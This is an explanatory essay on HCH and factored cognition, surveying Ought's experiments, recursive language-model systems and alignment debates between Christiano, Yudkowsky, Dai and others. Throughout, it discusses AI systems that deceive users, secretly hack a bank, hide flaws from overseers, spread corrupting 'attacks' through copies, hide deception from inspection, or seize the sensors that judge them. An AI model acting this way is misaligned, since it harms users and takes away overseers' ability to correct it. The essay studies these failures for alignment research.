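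The individual mistakes are more informative than the averages. One false claim was that a film was about high-school activists. In the supporting quotations, the critic called them "kids" and "brats", meaning to insult immature adults. Anyone who read the whole review could work this out from hints such as one of the film's characters having graduated from college. But the hints were spread across perhaps 5,000 characters of text, and no 200-character rebuttal could contain them. Ought hoped that larger trees and rebuttals written as arguments would help with such cases. Deeper trees might well fix this mistake, if someone thinks to ask how old the activists are.

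Owain Evans shared the results on LessWrong in *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments* (2020). Wei Dai, a longtime participant in alignment debates, later called the results not very conclusive and asked what had become of the further experiments Ought had planned. Nobody answered under the post. In 2022, Wentworth thought Ought was still trying to make factorization work with better interfaces and some machine learning.

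### The objection from real organizations

Wentworth thought the experiments had merely confirmed what anyone with a job already knew. His attack on problem factorization in 2022 was, by his own description, a one-sided rant that conveyed his intuitions more than his considered view. The argument in it, filled in from the discussion that followed, runs roughly like this:

1. The workers in HCH are humans or imitations of humans, so the record of human organizations is evidence about HCH.
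2. That record shows that people are bad at splitting cognitive problems that nobody has split before. Clean ways to divide a problem are scarce, and whoever could find them reliably would make a lot of money.
3. Bureaucracies mostly fail for lack of information, not for lack of good intentions. Most bureaucrats are decent people who are trying to help.
4. A method for aligning AI has to handle the large majority of real problems, so a steady supply of problems that people can't split is enough to sink it.

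He illustrated the second premise with a contract drafted by a business owner, who knows what they want, and a lawyer, who knows the law. Together they usually produce a worse contract than an owner who also knows the law. An engineer in the same discussion described teams of ten who designed better devices than any one member could, but only because they constantly explained things to each other until their knowledge overlapped. The engineer thought the project would collapse if a hundred people, each with a tenth of the time, replaced the team.

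Wei Dai's reply challenged the first and third premises. Real organizations have to manage people who want different things and limit how many they employ because labor is expensive, whereas HCH has one set of values and unlimited free labor. In the economic theories Dai had studied, most of the inefficiency of organizations comes from conflicting interests, and the models stop working without them. He asked why alignment and unlimited free labor would still not be enough.

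Wentworth replied that he had worked at startups of about twenty people who basically wanted the same thing, and they still had plenty of coordination problems. He argued that prices are useful even among people who agree, because they carry information about what things cost. Another participant agreed, describing a group house early in the pandemic where the housemates trusted each other completely but spent hours a week negotiating rules until they put a price on each unit of infection risk. Dai accepted that information is costly to gather, but didn't see why that should matter much when labor is free.

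Abundant labor does seem to answer part of the objection. A copy in HCH can ask five others to explain the same report, or have a hundred look for the bug that stopped the relay. Shah added that people would each have to learn an elaborate protocol, whereas a single trained model can learn it once and fill every position. Wentworth accepted this, but thought that anyone relying on it should test such protocols on humans first. Shah also argued that a hundred rounds of amplification with two subquestions each would approximate an organization of 2^100 workers, which could use strategies no human institution has tried. Wentworth replied that organizations tend to get worse as they grow.

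Free labor doesn't obviously fix a gap in H's own judgment. If H can't tell a real expert on tunnels from a confident fake, H probably can't tell which of the copies can, either. Someone defending HCH proposed that H could set up something like a scientific community, with many teams criticizing each other, and spend 99% of the effort on checking. Wentworth answered that H would still have to know which checks to ask for and what to do with the results. The main question seems to be whether recognizing good work mostly takes patience, which HCH has enough of, or years of background that nobody can pass on in a day, which adding more people won't supply. Wentworth's fourth premise is stronger than he needs, since a method that handled only some important problems would still be useful, but his argument about recognition doesn't depend on it.

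### Language models as the workers

When Ought ran its experiments, language models could barely take part. Ought built a system on GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, that split up questions such as "Where is the end of the river that originates in Shannon Pot?" and searched Google for the parts. It answered about 30% of the questions correctly. On estimation problems, such as how many cells a tiny frog has, its steps matched the human ones 15% of the time.

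Models now routinely split up tasks and hand the parts to copies of themselves. In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) store a long text outside the model and let the model write code that searches it, cuts out pieces and calls the model again on each one. This is close to HCH with pointers, since the model at the top never has to read the whole text. The method handled inputs more than ten times longer than the model could otherwise take in. Across the tests with GPT-5, it beat the common method of summarizing along the way by a median of 26%, at a comparable cost. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) uses a form closer still to weak HCH. The model opens a separate context for a subproblem, solves it there, possibly with further calls, and returns only the answer.

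The trees are very shallow, though. By default, the original system went down one level, so the copies couldn't delegate in turn. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026), a reproduction with two open models, DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2, reports that the models overthink and make redundant calls, apparently when the recursion goes deeper. This leads to long delays and badly formatted answers.

Long chains of tiny steps can work when the steps are known. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) uses the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs. With twenty disks, it takes just over a million moves. Each agent handles a single move, and several agents vote on that move until one option leads by a fixed number of votes. The system discards replies that show signs of trouble.

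A rough calculation shows why voting matters. If an agent picks the right move 99% of the time and otherwise always picks the same wrong one, a million moves without voting would contain about 10,000 errors. If agents instead vote on each move until one option leads by four votes, the wrong option wins about once in 96 million moves, and a million-move run has roughly a 99% chance of containing no errors. This assumes that the errors are independent. In HCH the voters are copies of one person, so a misunderstanding that H always has would win every vote. H would have to vary the wording or the approach for voting to help.

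A much larger test came in September 2026, when the AI company Anthropic published a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026), dozens of agents running its Claude model wrote the proof in 11 days in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The proof uses 29,500 intermediate theorems. Humans guided the mathematics only through occasional instructions about what to do next. In November, Martin and colleagues described in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026) how a team of 1,000 agents reproduced the result with general tools and a shared database.

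This is intellectual work on a far larger scale than anything Ought's volunteers did, and it is evidence against the view that large problems can't be solved by splitting them into thousands of pieces. In Anthropic's early attempts, the agents soon lost track of the state of the project, a problem the relay players would recognize, and stopped collaborating effectively. They succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform that DAPLab (2026), a research group at Columbia University, helped to build. It keeps a shared map of theorem statements and their dependencies, with a description of each statement in ordinary language, so that agents can see what still needs a proof and reuse each other's work.

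That arrangement differs from HCH in several ways. The agents shared a record that lasted for the whole project, whereas a copy in weak HCH knows only its question and the replies to its own subquestions. Lean rejected any proof with a faulty step, so an agent could use a theorem without trusting whoever had proved it. The agents also followed a simplified version of a proof that Andrew Wiles had published in 1995, so mathematicians had already worked out how to divide the problem into its main parts. HCH may have the better design in one respect, because it consists entirely of requests and responses. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes agents as working efficiently when they call each other like tools, with a clear request and response, but tending to stumble when they have to deal with each other as long-lived peers.

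Copies in strong HCH could share a map like Prove2Me's by passing a pointer to it. But no copy may overwrite anything, so two copies who each add a theorem return two different maps, and whoever asked them has to merge the two. Merging theorems is easy because Lean can check each proof regardless of where it came from. But two updated assessments of a tram line may contradict each other, and the person merging them must then decide which to keep, with only an hour to work and part of the evidence.

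## Would HCH want what the human wants?

Suppose the copies can do the work. They split the tram question sensibly, and whoever merges two conflicting assessments keeps the better one. The answer might still fail to serve the person who asked. The case for expecting HCH to serve them has four premises:

1. H is well-meaning and tries to help whoever asks.
2. H takes every step in the tree, and nothing else steers the result.
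3. The steps of a well-meaning H combine into a whole that keeps H's aims.
4. A model trained towards HCH matches that whole closely enough to keep those aims too.

Hubinger separates outer alignment, which is whether anyone would like a model that met its training target perfectly, from inner alignment, which is whether training produces a model that really pursues that target. Here the target is HCH. He is hopeful about this target because the tree consists entirely of humans and the builders control what those humans do. All the optimization, meaning whatever pushes answers towards some outcomes and away from others, should then come from the humans.

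By definition, H takes every step. Something else could still steer the result, because ideas can spread through a group for reasons that nobody in it chose.

### A well-meaning H might ignore the question

David Udell, then a philosophy PhD student, wrote in 2022 that HCH would be a trustworthy tool if its builders chose the human carefully. Joe Collman, who works on alignment, replied that H is an agent with views about the world, and so is HCH. In his deliberately contrived example, someone asks "What is the capital of France?", but H knows that outputting "42" will save the world and that any other output will doom it. H outputs "42", so HCH does too, and it fails at the task because it is aligned.

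A copy who has just read a question about France knows only what H knew at the start, so H has to learn about the "42" somehow. But an H who cares about the world could find out by asking copies whether anything matters more than the question at hand. Collman expected this to be the more practical problem. If the best question HCH can think of is worth a thousand times more than the one someone asked, H will answer the better question instead. H might also mislead people whom H would never mislead in ordinary life. Someone who acquires a trillion dollars may keep the same values but will probably promote them differently. Users could then no longer treat manipulation as proof that the system had gone wrong.

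Udell answered that the first system only has to be a research assistant. It can be meek and work on whatever people give it, even foolish questions, and they can use it to design a better system later. Collman didn't object to a meek assistant, but he said the argument that HCH is aligned doesn't imply that it would be meek. HCH is supposed to be aligned because it does what H would do, but a meek HCH would have to do something else whenever H would depart from the task. Showing that it is still aligned would then take another argument, and Collman hadn't seen one.

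Blocking answers that stray from the task wouldn't change what H wants. If H weren't allowed to write "42", H would look for a way to hint at it. Udell had also suggested giving H a rulebook, but if a situation provides stronger reasons to break the rules than anything in training, the training data don't determine what the model should do.

Many people stick to a role even when they think they could do more good outside it, and an H like that would make Collman's problem rarer. In most cases H can also answer "Paris" and add a warning. But the stakes of a research assistant's work can rise suddenly. Someone might get ordinary help with one component after another, then ask for the last piece of a design for very powerful AI. H's answer to that question may shape the whole future, which gives H more reason than ever to depart from the task.

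An older worry is that so much influence could corrupt whoever holds it. *Current thoughts on Paul Christano's research agenda* describes Christiano's strategy as having agents first gather influence and then use it for good. It objects that this division suits programmable systems much better than people, because power can corrupt people along the way. Christiano's reply disputed several other points but not this one. HCH is partly protected because every copy starts fresh and works for an hour or a day, rather than holding power for decades. But H could still be tempted in that time if H realizes what depends on the answer. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a severe critic of the overall approach, was less worried about this part. He was pretty much okay with giving Christiano "the keys to the universe", expecting to get them back.

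In the discussion under *Current thoughts on Paul Christano's research agenda*, Christiano wrote that an aligned AI needn't share the preferences people would have after long reflection, but it must be competent and help people stay in control while they reflect however they like. Another participant asked why anyone would call an AI competent if it couldn't work out those preferences. Christiano compared the situation to using a toaster. He would trust one built by a less capable engineer if he had watched it being built, even without a philosophical theory of toaster design. The other participant thought a toaster was easy to trust because one can see that it doesn't influence one's reasoning. A learned imitation of a human is much harder to inspect than a toaster.

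### Good people can run a bad machine

Alignment researchers call an agent corrigible if it is honest, helps people notice and correct its mistakes, and leaves them in control. A group of corrigible people may not be corrigible as a group.

Yudkowsky gave a counterexample in 2018. If good people are trained to carry out the steps of a computer program, each seeing only a symbol or two, their goodness has no effect on what the program does. He compared HCH to the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room, in which someone who knows no Chinese answers Chinese messages by following written rules. That person can't use the room to order the food they like, because they don't know what the symbols mean. Yudkowsky thought HCH would have the same problem with any idea too advanced for a single copy to grasp. His example was Hessian-free optimization, a way of training neural networks that uses second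 derivatives. If H can get only as far as algebra in a day, the tree might use the method without any copy knowing whether it served a good purpose.

Christiano agreed that good parts don't guarantee a good whole. But he argued that particular optimization pressures cause misalignment, and that one can try to keep them out. He wanted to start with weak agents that contain no harmful optimization, combine them in a way that adds none, and repeat. When a critic objected that such pressures exist even between ordinary employers and employees, Christiano replied that removing them was a goal he hadn't claimed to have reached. He named three pressures that worried him: optimization that people add on purpose to stay competitive, selection among ideas that spread through the tree, and harmful goal-seeking that H sometimes falls into.

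Two sensible questions can also lead to harmful optimization. In *Universality and security amplification*, Christiano imagines a tree that first asks "What does the user want?" and then asks which behavior is best according to those values. For the tram line, the first answer might be a list such as fast, cheap and quiet travel. The plan that scores best on this list might involve hiding a flaw from the city council, since a debate about the flaw would delay construction. In discussion with Christiano, William Saunders explained more generally that if a system optimizes for a rough model of someone's values, the person's corrections interfere with that optimization.

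Christiano preferred to ask what H should do given a best guess about the user's values. That wording leaves room for checking the guess with the user. But seeing why one wording is safer than the other takes some theory, and Christiano says H needs more than "just being sensible". Even a kind and careful H has to know which kinds of optimization cause trouble, and he called understanding this an important open problem.

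### Corrupting messages and self-repairing ideas

If H goes wrong at random, extra copies help. Christiano gives the example of an urge to watch the world burn that strikes H on one day in a million. A large group is very unlikely to contain more than one such copy at a time, so the others can outvote it. Extra copies don't help against an argument that persuades H to sabotage the work, because if ten copies read it, all ten will be persuaded. He uses the word "attack" for any sequence of messages that makes an agent stop cooperating.

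The first corrupted copy can then pass the attack on. Wei Dai pointed out that an outside adversary could use a computer to search for a message that looks harmless but leads some copy deep in the tree to produce an attack. Udell had assumed that no such adversary would have access to HCH. That assumption is hardly reasonable for a system that reads the internet, though it might be for an isolated research assistant.

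Charlie Steiner described a way HCH could go wrong even without an adversary. He borrowed the idea of an attractor from dynamical systems. In HCH, an attractor is a set of messages where a copy who reads one tends to write another from the same set. If very sad text makes H write very sad text, sadness can spread through many levels of the tree. The copies may still return an answer, but the mood affects what they ask and how they judge the replies.

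Attractors are robust because they repair themselves. If one copy writes something slightly less sad than usual, the next copy's reaction restores the tone. A pattern of flashing lights that hypnotized people into copying it would be a poor attractor, because one copying mistake could break the spell. Steiner expected strong attractors to look like ordinary human nature "turned up to 11". Attacks of the kind Wei Dai described are almost impossible to eliminate, but they may never appear unless someone searches for them. Attractors can appear unprompted, though changing the setup may get rid of them more easily. Udell said he had been imagining something like the flashing lights and that Steiner's account changed his mind.

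A commenter on Steiner's post argued that if researchers can solve the alignment problem at all, reliable imitations of them with more time should solve it too. If the imitations would drift into some strange attractor, the real researchers are presumably headed there as well. Steiner agreed that ordinary life has attractors but thought HCH would have worse ones, because all the copies share one psychology and pass each other far less information than a person carries from one day to the next. The commenter suggested putting a whole research community in the tree instead of one person, and letting each session last longer than two weeks.

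That would help with the shared psychology, but it wouldn't fully solve the problem of how H changes their mind. An H who knows they might be wrong about a philosophical question can ask copies for the arguments most likely to change their mind. The copies may return the arguments that are most persuasive to people like H, which aren't necessarily the correct ones.

### Letting each copy read less

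Christiano proposes defending against attacks by splitting every question until the pieces are too simple to contain an attack. Meta-execution does this by keeping the content of a task away from the copy who decides what to do next. For the defense to work, the pieces that H can't split further must be simpler than the simplest attack.

Christiano suggests measuring a question's complexity by imagining that H produces questions at random. If H produces question Q with probability µ(Q), its complexity is −log µ(Q), so rare questions count as complex. Half of the time, H picks a random question and then one of the N subquestions that come up in answering it. The probability of a subquestion Q′ is therefore at least the total probability of its possible parents (the questions that lead to it) divided by 2N. If no single parent accounts for more than 1/(2N) of that total, Q′ is at least as simple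 as each of them.

"When did the Spanish flu happen?" could be a subquestion of many larger questions, so it reveals little about its parent. With 16 subquestions per question, 2N is 32, or 2⁵, so each subquestion has to lose about five bits of information about its parent. Christiano was sure that this wasn't the right definition and expected someone to find a better one.

He felt fairly safe assuming that 10⁸ random questions would contain no attack on a careful H, but fairly unsafe assuming the same of 10³⁰. Someone who writes a question every 30 seconds produces about 200,000 a year, so ten people would need 50 years to reach 10⁸. He thought that even slightly deliberate searching would find attacks 10 to 1,000 times as fast, so the same ten people could do an equivalent search in three weeks to five years. That makes it practical to test the 10⁸ figure. A failed search by people would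 be weaker evidence about what a powerful AI might find.

Saunders (2018), in *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, calculated that such a limit, of 10⁸ to 10³⁰ possible inputs, would let H read only about 10 to 38 words of ordinary English, or 6 to 24 pixels in sixteen shades of grey. The question "Was the Spanish flu a cause of the Great Depression?" is ten words long, which already reaches the lower end of that range. Because the number of inputs is finite, one could in principle replace H with a giant table of H's responses to every input.

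Saunders called this "low bandwidth oversight", in contrast to the "high bandwidth" version in which a person reads freely for between 15 minutes and a day. He thought people easily confused the two, finding the high-bandwidth version plausible because it resembles ordinary people working together, then taking comfort from Christiano's confidence, which was mostly about the low-bandwidth version. Saunders became more nervous about the approach once he saw the difference. If a table can do H's job, someone has to work out explicitly how to reason, including about philosophy, before training begins, because they can no longer rely on H's common sense.

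Limiting message length doesn't stop every corrupting argument either. Collman noted that the first 280 characters only have to get the reader to ask for the next 280. The limit may also worsen Steiner's problem, since he expected cramped messages, among other things, to push copies away from normal human behavior.

### What H knows but cannot put into words

Wei Dai found another problem by thinking about translation. Someone who has learned French from thousands of examples can translate a sentence but can't write down everything they know about translating. They can only use that knowledge by looking at the sentence. If one copy sees only a noun and another sees only a verb, much of that knowledge becomes unavailable.

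Christiano accepted the example but proposed to keep splitting tasks. After enough rounds, the system might have no knowledge of French and be able only to suggest a dictionary. He called the resulting H an "impoverished overseer", able to respond only to the billion most common questions. Such an H may still be enough if many copies together can learn from outside sources, including human translators. Christiano had also played three rounds of a game in which two debaters argued about a picture by making simpler and simpler claims, until the judge could settle the matter by looking at one pixel. He thought the honest side could win quite easily, so the tree might recognize a cat without any copy seeing the cat. But three rounds are little evidence, and the question of whether a picture shows a cat at least has a right answer.

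Dai's more troubling point was that being helpful may be like knowing French. A good assistant draws on a lifetime of experience with people to interpret a request, notice when it is ambiguous, and weigh what the user said against what they would probably object to. Little of this is written down as rules. Copies who see only fragments may take requests too literally without realizing it. They could try to learn helpfulness from people outside the tree, but showing those people large pieces of a situation risks corrupting them, and showing them only small pieces loses the same knowledge again.

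Dai then imagined asking an AI to make money for him and having it secretly hack his bank because it didn't know he would object. Christiano called this a failure of competence. He said the AI would be incorrigible only if it kept the hack secret because it expected Dai to correct it. He hoped for a core of simple behavior that could make mistakes but would never work against correction, and that would get better at understanding people as the tree grows.

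After this exchange, Dai said he had seriously misunderstood what Christiano meant by "corrigible". Christiano said that his public writing had been unclear, that he had no simple definition, and that Dai's objection was reasonable but not decisive. He had already conceded in *Prize for probable problems* that a closely related difficulty might "totally kill" his approach. The difficulty is that some important parts of thinking may be both too big to learn safely from a human and impossible to split safely.

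The defense against corruption therefore weakens the argument's starting point. People are inclined to trust H because they trust a person who reads the whole situation, and that trust is less justified the less each copy reads.

### A model that only roughly matches HCH

Yudkowsky thought exact imitation of a human would be a real advance. Suppose someone trains a system to write programs that solve a Rubik's Cube. They can easily check that a program solves the puzzle, but it's much harder to check that it doesn't also do something else, such as use the computer's memory to send out phone signals. An exact imitation of an honest programmer wouldn't add hidden behavior like this.

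But he expected exact imitation to be harder than outperforming humans. Imitating the style of Shusaku, a nineteenth-century Go master, well enough to fool scholars would take more skill than beating him. An AI that could imitate a whole person would already be very powerful, and its builders would have to make it safe before they could use it to build anything safe.

Whether an inexact imitation wants what the human wants depends on the kind of error. A copy that behaves just like Christiano but is five IQ points less intelligent would probably be fine, whereas a copy that merely fools human judges could do anything the judges can't detect. Iterated amplification adds to the problem because each new model imitates a team that includes earlier imitations. The original human's good values have to survive the errors of both the new model and the earlier ones in every round.

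Christiano agreed that perfect imitation was implausible and said he wasn't relying on it. He wanted models that might "mess up all over the place" but would never optimize for something harmful. He would try to get them by having a smarter overseer look inside each model for hidden effects, and by searching for situations in which the model would behave badly. If someone convinced him that either was impossible, he would largely accept that he was "doomed".

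They returned to the question later in 2018. Yudkowsky expected training to produce a model that mostly did the right thing but had "weird squiggles" that unusual inputs would expose. Christiano proposed to keep training on the unusual inputs as they turned up. He thought ordinary errors would be tolerable as long as the model never made one that prevented later correction, and that it could stay well away from errors of that kind. Another participant doubted that catastrophic errors could be separated from ordinary ones this way if the AI was doing something important, since many small decisions can go wrong together. Christiano gave at least a one-in-three chance that a solution would keep working as AI grew more capable, and took Yudkowsky to be more than 90% sure that it wouldn't.

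Hubinger proposes a similar check, in which H and copies of the current model inspect that model whenever the training target changes. This team is at least as strong as any target the model has imitated. The model could still become stronger than its targets by finding more efficient ways to reach the same answers, and he thinks it has to do this to be competitive. Because a deceptive model might hide its deception, he suggests the simpler check of whether the model chooses answers for their closeness to HCH's or for their effects.

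AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, raises related concerns about AI systems that do alignment research. Training pressure tends to leave the mistakes that reviewers are least likely to catch. Models with the same weights and training data may make the same mistakes. Even correct results, if combined badly, can produce an overconfident safety assessment. A tree of copies of one model would have all of these problems.

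### How much should depend on HCH being good

Christiano later became more guarded about how much HCH guarantees. When people described it as a human thinking for a very long time, he said this was what he had in mind if all went well. But that description assumes the human stays aligned throughout, which isn't automatic for HCH or for a real person who somehow lived for 10,000 years.

In 2023 OpenAI announced a plan, led in part by Jan Leike, to build AI systems that would help with alignment research. It drew on recursive reward modeling, in which people use AI assistants to evaluate the next AI's work and train it on those evaluations. Leike's argument for safety depends on whether a team of weaker agents can catch a stronger one that is trying to cheat. His example was whether a smart AI could slip malicious code past a motivated human who has help from an equally smart AI. An experiment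 could answer that without settling whether H's enlightened judgment is any good. Christiano remarked that Leike's argument "doesn't depend on goodness of HCH".

In the same discussion, Wei Dai asked Christiano why HCH was a sensible target at all when human reasoning is so unreliable. Dai noted that most professional decision theorists hold a view of rational choice that he considers mistaken. If H is one of them, a bigger tree may just produce a more elaborate defense of that view.

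Christiano didn't expect either debate or iterated amplification to scale indefinitely without major conceptual progress. A large part of the reason was obfuscated arguments, which contain a flaw that nobody can find among the steps. He saw little sign yet that these would cause practical problems for modestly superhuman systems. He still considered splitting up tasks a core part of alignment work at the big laboratories.

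As far as Christiano could tell, he and Leike disagreed over how to judge an AI's work. Christiano preferred to evaluate proposed actions before anyone carried them out. This is safer, but the AI may lose useful abilities because its overseers can't evaluate consequences that only it understands. If they judge it by results instead, it can use everything it knows, but eventually the best way to get good results may be to seize control of the sensors that report them.
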